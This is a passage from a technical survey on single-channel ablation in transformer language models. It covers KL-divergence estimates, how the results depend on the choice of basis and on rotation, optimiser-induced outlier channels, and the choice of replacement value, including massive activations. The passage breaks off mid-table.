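$$\tfrac12\, v^\top H v = \tfrac12\sum_i v_i^2 H_{ii} + \sum_{i<j} v_i v_j H_{ij}$$

If the channels contribute equally and independently, the cross terms in the second sum cancel on average. Ablating one channel then gives a KL of 8/4,096, or about 0.002 nats, even though no channel is redundant under these assumptions. The square-root relation that Felicio found for compressed models implies that this ablation would change the top choice at roughly 0.6 to 2.5 percent of tokens.

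A total of 8 nats is a plausible order of magnitude. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) kept only the 128 most sensitive directions of a middle layer's vector in several modern models, including Mistral-7B. This changed the output by 5 to 10 nats. As Bell notes, the disturbance is far too large for the quadratic approximation, so the figure is only a guide to scale.

The assumption of independence matters more than the total KL. If all 4,096 channels instead push the logits in the same direction, their shifts add up before the squaring, so each channel supplies 1/4,096 of the shift but only 1/4,096² of the KL, or about 0.0000005 nats. The same happens when a later layer sums a signal spread equally over a hundred channels, where removing one channel produces only 0.01 percent of the KL from removing them all. A model with no redundancy could therefore have single-channel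 KLs of 0.002 nats or of less than a millionth of a nat. Channels can also push against each other, and then their separate KLs add up to more than the total.

Measurements on GPT-2 small allow a rough estimate for a real network. Bell added independent random noise to all 768 channels of the last token's vector at layer 6. The last column below shows values extrapolated from the result for noise of 0.5, using the square law.

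| Standard deviation of the noise | Average KL (nats) | Square-law value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.456 |
| 2 | 2.513 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 4.784 | 11.4 |

Because the noise in one channel is unrelated to the noise in another, the cross terms cancel on average, and the total KL is the sum of 768 single-channel effects. At a noise level of 0.5, the average effect is about 0.00015 nats per channel. The noise disturbed every channel at once, so no signal had an undisturbed copy.

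An ablation usually changes a channel by more than 0.5. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured an average distance of 81.59 between two real activations entering layer 6. If all channels varied equally, this distance would imply that each has a standard deviation of about 2.1. Replacing a channel of average sensitivity with its mean would then produce a KL of 0.0026 nats, about 17 times as much as the noise did. Most channels should produce a smaller KL, because a few of GPT-2's channels vary far more than the others and account for much of the distance.

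Equal shares are an idealisation, because directions in the stream differ greatly in sensitivity. In *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the eigenvalues of $H$ in GPT-2 small fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The effective number of sensitive directions was 2 to 17 percent of the stream's width, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2 percent, or about eight directions out of 4,096.

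The channels could still have equal shares despite this concentration. If the output responded to a single direction with the same weight on all 4,096 coordinates, every channel would have the same $H_{ii}$. How the sensitive directions line up with the channels depends on the choice of coordinates. But the outlier channels show that the shares are unequal, which lowers the baseline for the others. If ten channels in the invented model accounted for 4 of the 8 nats, the remaining 4,086 would average about 0.001 nats each.

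### Where the approximation breaks down

In Bell's noise test, the square law works well at noise levels between 0.1 and 0.5, underestimates the KL at 1 and 2, and predicts more than twice the measured KL at 5. Over the whole range, the KL grew with about the 1.64th power of the noise instead of the square, and Bell concluded that the approximation holds only for small noise. Zeroing some of the outlier channels in the previous section raised the loss by a nat or more, so the formula is not reliable for them.

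Thresholds cause a different error. The later layer in the earlier example responds in full whenever the sum of 100 channels exceeds 60. While the sum is well above 60, a small change has no effect and $H$ is zero. The formula then correctly predicts that removing one channel does nothing, but it also wrongly predicts that removing 50 does nothing. Trained networks do have regions where small changes have little effect.

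Normalisation adds a third problem, because its rescaling is far from linear when a very large channel is removed. Suppose a channel accounts for 90 percent of the sum of squares before an RMSNorm. Zeroing it makes the other normalised values grow by 216 percent, while the linear approximation in the formula predicts 90 percent. For a channel with 1 percent of the sum of squares, the values grow by about 0.5 percent and the approximation predicts 1 percent, a difference too small to matter. Both Mudarisov and colleagues and *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* also require the normalisation's divisor to stay well away from zero.

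Most channels are neither huge nor close to dominating the normalisation, so the formula should work reasonably well for them. Comparing the predicted and measured KL for each channel would show where the formula fails.

### Attention heads as a point of comparison

Bell also ablated single attention heads of GPT-2 small, 12 in each of five layers. Each head brings in information from other tokens. The median KL per layer ranged from 0.0008 to 0.0019 nats, and the largest value among the 60 heads was 0.005. A feed-forward block had about 24 times as much effect as the most influential head.

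Whole attention heads thus have KLs of the same order as a single channel's equal share. The comparison is loose, because a head makes only one of many contributions to the stream, while a channel holds the sum of all earlier contributions to one coordinate. Still, it shows that a KL around 0.001 nats is ordinary for a part of this model.

But heads in the same model can look far more important in another experiment. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, prompted GPT-2 small with lists of four words, each followed by its first three words again, and measured the log-probability of the fourth word coming next. Zeroing five heads one at a time lowered it by an average of 0.412 nats. Three of these heads are in the first layer, where no head in Bell's test had a KL above 0.0021.

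The measure explains part of the gap, because a KL of 0.002 nats corresponds to a typical change of about 0.06 in a token's log-probability. That change is roughly the square root of twice the KL. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the texts and from differences in how the two experiments removed the heads.

Such differences can be large. Huang found that a program meant to zero one attention head instead zeroed a block of channels in the attention layer's combined output, after the heads had been mixed. Its results were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (correlation 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

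### Controls that give a raw KL a meaning

A raw KL mixes the distance an ablation moves the vector with the output's sensitivity to that movement. To separate them, an experimenter can move the same vector by the same distance in random directions. In the quadratic approximation, the average KL over random directions of length $|x_i|$ is $\tfrac12 x_i^2$ times the average sensitivity of all $d$ channels, so the distance cancels out of the ratio:

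$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{zeroing channel } i)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{random change of equal length})} \approx \frac{H_{ii}}{\frac1d\sum_j H_{jj}}$$

If the ratio is near 1, the output is about as sensitive to this channel as to the average one, even if the raw KL is tiny. A ratio of 0.01 needs an explanation, which could be redundancy, repair by later layers, or that the model doesn't use the channel.

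The control needs many random draws because the output is sensitive to so few directions. Mudarisov and colleagues found that, at almost every layer, changes along sensitive directions did orders of magnitude more damage than changes of equal length along insensitive ones. If there are effectively eight sensitive directions, the KL of a single random draw varies by about 50 percent around its average. Averaging a hundred draws reduces the uncertainty in that average to about 5 percent.

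The kind of random direction also matters. Lee and Heimersheim shifted the layer 6 vector in GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens of web text. Directions drawn uniformly at random changed the output less than random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations. Directions that subtracted part of the original activation changed the output more than comparable directions that didn't. Zero ablation always subtracts part of the original vector, so comparing it with a uniform random control could make a channel look more important than it is. Reporting both a uniform control and one that matches the variation of real activations would show how much the choice matters.

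*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compared targeted and random changes to a model's internal state on prompts where the model failed after small alterations. Moving the state partway towards its value on the unaltered prompt improved the correct answer's margin by 2.153, while random changes of equal length improved it by 0.013.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) argues that matching the length is not enough because a random direction usually does less damage, so it adjusts the length until both interventions change the output equally. That makes sense for studying what models can report about their computation. For single-channel ablation, the same adjustment would remove the difference in sensitivity that the control should reveal.

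Ordinary channels or heads can also serve as controls. Huang picked the five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half, alongside 1,000 random groups of five. The chosen heads scored 0.412 nats, while the random groups averaged 0.029 and groups from the same layers averaged 0.051, so the result was clearly more than a general effect of ablation. Using separate halves also avoids the selection effect that inflates the top ranks in Roh and colleagues' results.

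Very small KL values also need to be compared with numerical noise. If two runs of the same model rounded each logit independently in bf16, the variance formula gives a spurious KL of up to 0.0003 nats for the smallest rounding step that Felicio reported and 0.005 nats for the largest. The equal share of 0.002 nats lies within that range. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* avoided most of this problem by computing in 32 bits and left out effects below 0.00001 nats. An experimenter can estimate the noise in KL by running the intact model twice with different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

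A single-channel KL means little without the KL from ablating every channel in the layer. Suppose ablating one of 4,096 channels gives a KL of 0.0004 nats. That is about a fifth of an equal share of the total if ablating all of them gives 8 nats, but more than three times an equal share if ablating all of them gives 0.5 nats.

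## Does the result depend on the choice of coordinates?

The calculations in the previous section used the channels as axes for the residual stream. We could describe the same vector with other axes, just as we can give a position on a map by north and east or by north-east and south-east. In most current models, a researcher can switch to new axes without changing any output, but the single-channel KLs change, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

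### Rotating a model without changing its output

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that this switch is possible for transformers with RMSNorm. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Without its scaling weights, RMSNorm only divides a vector by a multiple of its length. It therefore makes no difference whether we rotate before or after normalising:

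$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$$

The scaling weights $\gamma_i$ would break this identity, because each one applies to a single channel. But a matrix multiplication always follows the normalisation, so we can fold the weights into that matrix and leave the normalisation without any. With $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix of the $\gamma_i$, the rotated model has the weights

$$W_E \to QW_E, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to QW_{\text{out}}, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}\Gamma Q^\top, \qquad W_U \to W_U\Gamma Q^\top$$

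Here $W_E$ contains the starting vectors, $W_{\text{out}}$ is any matrix that writes to the stream, and $W_{\text{in}}$ is any matrix that reads from it. $Q$ also rotates any bias that a layer adds to the stream. Each layer now multiplies $W_{\text{in}}\Gamma Q^\top$ by $Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, so the two rotations cancel. The numbers in the stream change, but every attention pattern, neuron activation and logit stays the same.

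Models with LayerNorm need one more step, because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the channels. This subtraction is a matrix multiplication, so Ashkboos and colleagues applied it to the starting vectors and to everything the layers write. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm's standard deviation equals the root mean square. The shifts $\beta_i$ can go into the biases of the next matrix.

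BERT is different because it normalises the stream itself. This means that in general we can't fold its scaling weights into other weights, and its architecture does single out the channels.

In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotated Llama-2 models so that they could store the numbers in 4 bits, which is difficult when a few values are extreme. The entries of the rotation matrix all have the same magnitude, so each new channel is an equally weighted mixture, with random signs, of all the old ones. In the tenth layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the input to the feed-forward part had clear outliers before the rotation and none afterwards. Apart from rounding, the rotation left the output unchanged.

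Both versions of Llama-2 compute the same function, but channel 17 is a different direction in each. The single-channel KL therefore depends on the basis as well as the function.

### What a rotation does to single-channel KLs

Zeroing channel $i$ of the rotated model has the same effect as removing one direction from the original model's vector:

$$x \to x - (q_i \cdot x)\,q_i$$

where $q_i$ is row $i$ of $Q$. An experimenter can therefore measure the KLs for any rotated basis without changing the model's weights. The following examples are calculations with the quadratic approximation from the previous section, not measurements.

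Suppose a stream has two channels and holds the vector $(2, 0)$, and the output responds only to the first channel, with sensitivity $h$. Zeroing the first channel gives a KL of $\tfrac12 \cdot 2^2 \cdot h = 2h$, and zeroing the second gives 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the vector to $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ and every entry of the sensitivity matrix to $h/2$. Zeroing either channel then gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot h/2 = 0.5h$. The rotation therefore changes the single-channel KLs from $(2h, 0)$ to $(0.5h, 0.5h)$, while zeroing both channels together still gives $2h$.

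The most important channel now looks only a quarter as important, although the function is the same and has no added redundancy. The effect is far larger with more channels. If the output depends on one direction spread evenly over $d$ channels, and ablating that direction gives a KL of $K$ nats, then ablating any single channel gives a KL of only $K/d^2$, as in the previous section. For $K = 2$ and $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 0.0000001 nats. In a basis with an axis along that direction, ablating the channel on that axis would give a KL of 2 nats, and ablating any of the other 4,095 would give a KL of zero.

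A rotation can also make KLs larger. In the earlier example of redundancy, two channels hold the same value and a later layer can use either, so zeroing one of them does not change the output. After a 45-degree rotation, one new channel holds the shared value and the other holds zero. Zeroing the first removes both copies and changes the output as much as zeroing both original channels would. Whether a model can lose any one of its channels with little effect therefore also depends on the axes.

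We can compare the native channels with a random basis. For a direction chosen uniformly at random, the expected KL at one token is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big] \approx \frac{\|x\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H + 2\,x^\top H x}{2d(d+2)}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of all the channels' sensitivities. The first term is what we would expect if the vector's length and the output's sensitivity were unrelated. The second is a correction for the extent to which the vector points along sensitive directions. The table applies the formula to three invented models with 4,096 channels.

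| What the output depends on | Average single-channel KL, own basis | Average KL, random basis |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, costing 2 nats | 0.0005 | 0.0000004 |
| One direction, costing 2 nats, spread evenly over all channels | 0.0000001 | 0.0000004 |
| All channels, in equal and independent shares of 8 nats | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Rotation lowers the average more than a thousandfold in the first model and has almost no effect on it in the third. An average of 0.002 nats in both bases would suggest that the channels, on average, have no special relation to what the output depends on.

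A channel with huge values distorts this comparison. In XLNet's last layer, a random rotation would spread the outlier, whose average value is 180, across every channel and raise the typical value from 0.77 to about 6.5. If the output were equally sensitive to both, zeroing a typical rotated channel would produce about 70 times as much KL as zeroing a typical native one. The native channels would look unimportant mainly because the outlier is in only one of them. Mean ablation avoids most of this problem if the large value is nearly constant. Rotating only the ordinary channels is another option.

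Experiments that removed random directions from real models found small effects, as we would expect from the formula. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed directions fitted to particular concepts and measured how much less the model's internal states separated by concept. Removing the fitted directions reduced the separation by 66.3 percent on average. The paper also removed ten random directions for each combination of concept and model, and their median effect was about 2,500 times smaller. A random direction's squared overlap with any fixed direction is $1/d$ on average, so removing it should take away very little of any particular signal.

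Removing a direction can change a model's output even when it has little effect on the behaviour being measured. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction associated with a behaviour it calls derailing, at every layer. Derailing fell from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one half of the test and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, but it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, so its KL can't have been zero.

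### Why the native channels are not arbitrary

If training had produced a random basis, ablating a native channel would be no different from removing a random direction. One reason to expect this is that, apart from the scaling weights, nothing in a transformer with RMSNorm distinguishes one set of axes from another.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the channels in trained models differ from other directions in the residual stream. They used a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. On a test batch of about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 channels in which at least one value exceeded 6 in magnitude.

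To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured the kurtosis of each token's vector:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Kurtosis is high when a few values are far from the rest. In a random basis, each feature adds a small, roughly bell-shaped set of values to the channels, and the total should have a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3. High kurtosis is evidence of a special basis, but a kurtosis of 3 would not rule one out, because the features' own values could follow a bell curve.

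They then tried to find the cause by elimination. They first replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that had a single scaling weight for all channels, so that the normalisation didn't depend on the axes. The extreme values remained and, if anything, became more extreme. Next they considered rounding. Computers add numbers of very different sizes imprecisely, so keeping large values in separate channels might help. But rotating the trained single-scale model barely changed its loss of about 3.02 nats, much less than retraining from a different random start did.

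In a third experiment, they separated the stream's axes from those of the layers' weights by training a model with a fixed random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. The model learned as well as the original. The kurtosis in the stream was about 3, and the heavy tails appeared instead in the coordinates in which the layers' weights were stored. When every read and write had its own rotation, only small traces of the heavy tails remained. The layers therefore seem to build up the outliers together and need shared coordinates to do it.

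This pointed to Adam, the usual algorithm for updating a model's weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss. Adam instead gives each weight $j$ its own step size:

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\,\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}+\varepsilon}$$

where $m_j$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v_j$ is a running average of the gradient's square, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is $(10, 0.1)$. Gradient descent moves the first weight a hundred times as far as the second, whatever the axes. Adam moves both equally far. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, let Adam take its step and rotate back, it moves only the first weight. The same loss thus leads to different updates in different coordinates.

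Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, showed that the only rotations and reflections that leave Adam's results unchanged are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. Adam can therefore favour a particular set of axes, but not their numbering. Singh also trained transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. With Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention were 56 percent apart. With gradient descent, the copies stayed the same up to rounding. These rotations act inside the heads, not on the residual stream, but the mechanism is the same.

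Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause but had not tested this by changing the optimiser. In a later test on a 12-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, training with Adam produced a kurtosis above 100. When the same model was trained by gradient descent with momentum, the kurtosis stayed near 3 throughout, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is good evidence that Adam causes the effect, at least in a small model.

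Results from larger models are less clear. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, compared Adam with SOAP, an optimiser that applies Adam in rotated coordinates that it updates during training. In a 125-million-parameter model, switching to SOAP lowered their version of kurtosis, whose minimum is 1, from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved predictions. But they also got far smaller outliers with Adam when they removed the usual normalisation and stabilised training in other ways. Normalisation without scaling weights treats all axes alike, so it can't determine which channels become outliers, though it can still affect how large the outliers grow.

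Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested several changes in models with 1.4 billion parameters and reported excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. Muon is an optimiser whose updates don't depend on the axes.

| Training set-up | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
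| Muon for everything | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, one scaling weight per normalisation, extra embedding matrices | 0.04 |

Training only the embeddings (the matrices that turn tokens into starting vectors and final vectors into logits) with Adam kept most of the outliers. Keeping a separate scaling weight for each channel also preserved them, to a lesser degree. Elhage and colleagues had removed those weights and still found outliers, presumably because Adam trained the rest of their model. Several parts of training can favour the native axes, and removing one may leave the others in place.

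The choice of optimiser only partly explains large values. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) found the smallest gap between the largest and the median activation with Muon, but the gap grew with the learning rate for every optimiser it tested. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outlier channels are useful because a very large value makes RMSNorm shrink all the other channels, which lets the model control their strength. The persistently large channels disappeared when the model had extra scaling weights that could do this instead. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may benefit from having very large values along some direction, and training with Adam may put that direction on a single channel.

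Results from Adam-trained models might not carry over to newer ones. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) describe Muon and SOAP as ordinary methods applied in rotated coordinates. They propose an optimiser that chooses its rotation differently and trained models about 1.3 times as fast as Adam. They also note that developers who use Muon often keep Adam for the embeddings. In experiments by Park and colleagues, doing so was enough to preserve large outliers. A study of single-channel KL should therefore name the optimiser used for each part of the model.

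### Are ordinary channels special too?

The outliers are a small minority, and the other channels could still be close to arbitrary. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on 12 models from six families, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They recorded the models' internal states on 627 sentences. For each channel of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the best-correlated channel of another model, then measured the pair's correlation on the rest. If channels were arbitrary, rotating one model's stream at random would not change the average correlation.

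De Varda and colleagues found that the choice of coordinates made a small difference. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native channels and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the native channels did better in all 12 pairs of models. The native channels also did better on average when the target was a linguistic property, such as grammaticality or how pleasant a word's meaning is, with differences of 0.018 to 0.054. However, the best rotation the researchers could find matched the targets much better than the native channels did, and the researchers call the axes partially canonical.

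The advantage comes mostly from training. In Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, it rose from 0.003 before training, which is not clearly different from zero, to 0.014 at the last checkpoint, and was still growing. One possible mechanism, which the experiments didn't test, is that some channels receive most of their input from a few feed-forward neurons and respond to the same things as those neurons.

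They also fitted linear predictors of the linguistic properties to the stream. In every model, the predictors relied on fewer channels in the native basis than after a random rotation. This suggests that ablating the right channel could remove more of such a property than ablating a random direction would. But a fitted predictor may not use the same channels as the model's later layers, and we can't infer the effect of an ablation from correlations.

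McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, came to a seemingly different conclusion. McCann compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models with different random starting points, and found the rotation that best mapped one model's stream onto another's. The rotation's distance from no rotation was within 0.1 percent of the value expected for a random rotation, and its eigenvalues also looked random.

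These statistics can't distinguish a random rotation from a random renumbering of the channels. With 512 channels, a random renumbering typically has almost the same distance, again within about 0.1 percent, and its eigenvalues are also spread around the circle. The difference matters because renumbering only reorders the list of single-channel KLs. A more useful check would be the largest entry in each row of the matrix, which is 1 for a renumbering and typically about 0.14 for a random rotation. De Varda and colleagues found a small preference for the native channels using a matching test that does not depend on the numbering. I would give that test more weight on this question.

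The native channels are thus a real but partial structure, and their KLs should be compared with those from a rotated basis. Timkey and van Schijndel, Kovaleva and colleagues, and Roh and colleagues all compared channels only with other channels. An experimenter could add the missing control by removing a few hundred random directions at the same layer, on the same texts and with the same replacement rule, and plotting their sorted KLs beside those of the channels. Unlike the equal-length control in the previous section, which isolates sensitivity, this one should let the length of the removed component vary, because the size of a channel's values is part of what might make it special. If the two curves nearly coincide, the channels' KLs are small because the output's dependence is spread thinly over thousands of dimensions, and they would be just as small for directions that nobody has reason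 to call units of the model. If the native curve has a much higher peak and a lower tail, training has concentrated some of what matters to the output in a few channels, and the low KLs elsewhere may reflect this concentration more than redundant copies of information.

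## Does it matter what value replaces the channel?

Ablating a channel means replacing its value with another number. Most of the single-channel studies described so far used zero, an arbitrary choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a part of a trained network. In one well-known model, setting at most four numbers to zero destroys the predictions, but setting them to their averages has no measurable effect.

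### Four replacement values

Let $X$ be a random text from the corpus, $x_i(X)$ the channel's value on it and $p_X$ the intact model's prediction. If the experimenter sets the channel to $a$, the prediction becomes $q_{X,a}$. For a given channel and layer, the average damage depends only on $a$:

$$K(a)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_X\,\|\,q_{X,a})\big]$$

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines three common ablation methods and proposes a fourth. When KL divergence measures the damage, each method evaluates $K$ at a different point. The last column of the table applies the quadratic approximation to a channel with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, assuming the same sensitivity $H$ on every text.

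| Method | Replacement value | Average KL | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | $K(0)$ | $\tfrac12 H(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$ |
| Mean | $\mu=\mathbb{E}[x_i(X)]$ | $K(\mu)$ | $\tfrac12 H\sigma^2$ |
| Resample | $x_i(X')$, from an independent text $X'$ | $\mathbb{E}_{X'}[K(x_i(X'))]$ | $H\sigma^2$ |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that minimises $K$ | $K(a^*)$ | $\tfrac12 H\sigma^2$ |

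For the earlier example of a channel with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the four KLs are in the ratio 10 : 1 : 2 : 1. Resampling gives twice the KL of mean ablation because the original value and its replacement both vary. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a part's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

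Zero and mean ablation should therefore agree when the averages are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this pattern for units involved in grammar. In five models, including Llama and Mistral, the averages were tiny, and the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

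If the sensitivity varies from text to text, the best constant is no longer the plain mean. Minimising $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[H(x_i-a)^2]$ gives

$$a^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[H x_i]}{\mathbb{E}[H]}$$

The best constant replacement is an average of the channel's values that gives more weight to texts on which the output is sensitive to the channel. The plain mean can therefore be a poor replacement, sometimes worse than zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in image classifiers.

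### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the prediction. Deletion is the loss of information about the text that later layers would have used. Spoofing is harm done by the new value itself. The new value may lead later layers to process the text as if it were a different text, or be inconsistent with the other channels in a way that never occurred in training.

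They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs. It assigns probability 1 to the first label on one input and to the second label on the other, and only the ablated part distinguishes the inputs. Without that information, its best option is to give each label a probability of one half, which yields a KL of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. If the experimenter instead inserts the value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the KL is infinite. Both interventions delete the same information, so the extra damage comes entirely from spoofing.

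All four methods in the table choose the replacement independently of the text. Li and Janson call this total ablation and prove that no total ablation does less damage on average than optimal ablation. Let $A$ be the replacement, which may be random. Because $A$ is independent of $X$, the average KL when $A=a$ is simply $K(a)$. By definition, $K(a^*)\le K(a)$ for every $a$. Averaging over the possible values of $A$ gives

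$$K(a^*)\le\mathbb{E}_A[K(A)]$$

Zero and mean ablation are the cases in which $A$ is a constant. The proof requires $A$ to be independent of the text, because a replacement that depended on the text could equal the original value and do no damage. The proof therefore does not cover counterfactual ablation, which takes the value from a matched text, such as the same sentence with different names. If the experimenter overwrites the channel at every token, $a$ stands for a list of values, one per position, and the best list may do less damage than any single constant.

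Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using prompts in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1 percent of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0 percent of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7 percent of the effect of resampling. Since all four methods remove the component's information completely, Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under the other methods came from the choice of replacement.

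The second and third percentages differ by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of two between mean and resample ablation in the quadratic approximation. But if sensitivity is constant, optimal and mean ablation should have the same effect, and here their effects differed by a factor of three. Either the sensitivity varies widely between prompts or the changes were too large for the approximation. The gap may be smaller for single channels, because a channel has only one number per token position, while an attention head writes many numbers that the search for the best constant can adjust.

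In larger models, the effect of the replacement value ranges from slight to severe. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced a random half of the values inside Mistral-7B's attention heads. The loss rose from 1.89 in the intact model to 2.35 with each unit's most common value, the best replacement they tried. It rose to 2.43 with means, to 2.49 with zeros, and to between 4.5 and 5.9 with resampling, which used values recorded on random or machine-generated text. The increase under resampling was five to seven times the increase under mean ablation, far more than the factor of two. One possible reason is that the resampled values all came from the same kind of unrelated text, so they gave later layers a consistent but wrong signal.

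*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons that contributed most to language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy fell by 19.6 points when the replacement values came from counterfactual inputs and by 6.2 points when they were means. By contrast, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics and found similar drops under zero ablation (40.6) and mean ablation (36.3).

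### What a small KL rules out

Because of spoofing, a large KL may mean that later layers needed the channel's information, that the replacement misled them, or both. A small KL doesn't have this ambiguity, because by the inequality above, the result of any total ablation is an upper bound on the effect of optimal ablation. If zeroing a channel gives a KL of 0.0001 nats, replacing it with the best constant gives at most 0.0001 nats, so an experimenter doesn't need to run optimal ablation to check that its effect is also small.

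The bound applies only to the corpus, layer, token positions and direction of KL that the experimenter used, and only to this channel when all the others are intact. It shows only that some constant can replace the channel's actual values. The model may still depend on which constant is used.

In the earlier example, a channel has the value 10 at one token in a hundred, and the output is sensitive to it there. At all other tokens the channel is zero and doesn't influence the output. Zeroing it gave an average KL of 0.01 nats, and replacing it with its mean, 0.1, gives almost the same result. But setting it to 10 everywhere gives a KL of zero in the quadratic approximation, because this leaves the channel unchanged at the sensitive tokens and has no effect at the others. The channel therefore has no effect under optimal ablation, although the predictions at the sensitive tokens depend on its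 value being 10.

A small KL under zero ablation is stronger evidence that the model can do without the channel than a small KL under mean ablation, because zeroing removes both the channel's average level and its variation. Mean ablation removes only the variation, so the model may still need the average level.

### When the level matters and the variation does not

Massive activations are the most extreme known example. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in only two channels and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The two largest average about 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, while the median magnitude is about 0.2.

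They overwrote these values, at most four per text, at the layer where they first appear. Replacing them with zeros raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Replacing them with their average values left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94 percent. In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 with zeros and stayed at 4.88 with averages. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized values did no harm.

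The massive values vary by only about 5 percent from text to text, and the model's output evidently depends on almost none of this variation. The output does depend on their average level, which mean ablation preserves, so a near-zero KL under mean ablation doesn't show that a channel is unused.

It also matters which mean the experimenter uses. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged only over the positions where massive activations occur, but a study of single channels would normally average over all tokens. If one token in a text of 4,096 has the value 2,557 and the rest average about zero, the channel's mean is roughly 0.6. Replacing 2,557 with 0.6 is practically the same as zeroing it. "Mean ablation" of the same channel could therefore leave the model intact or ruin it, depending on which positions the experimenter averages over.

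A result from Llama-3-8B supports this. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, set three channels with massive activations to zero or to their per-layer median, at all tokens and in all layers. The loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, while doing the same to random channels raised it by at most 0.18. The test used only eight texts, but the difference is far too large for the small sample to explain.

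Not all massive activations are this important. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zero and mean tests on many more models, using separate means for the first token and for later tokens. The table gives some of their results on Wikipedia text, with the perplexities also converted into a rise in loss.

| Model | Intact perplexity | Massive activations set to zero | Rise in loss (nats) |
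|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 15.5 |
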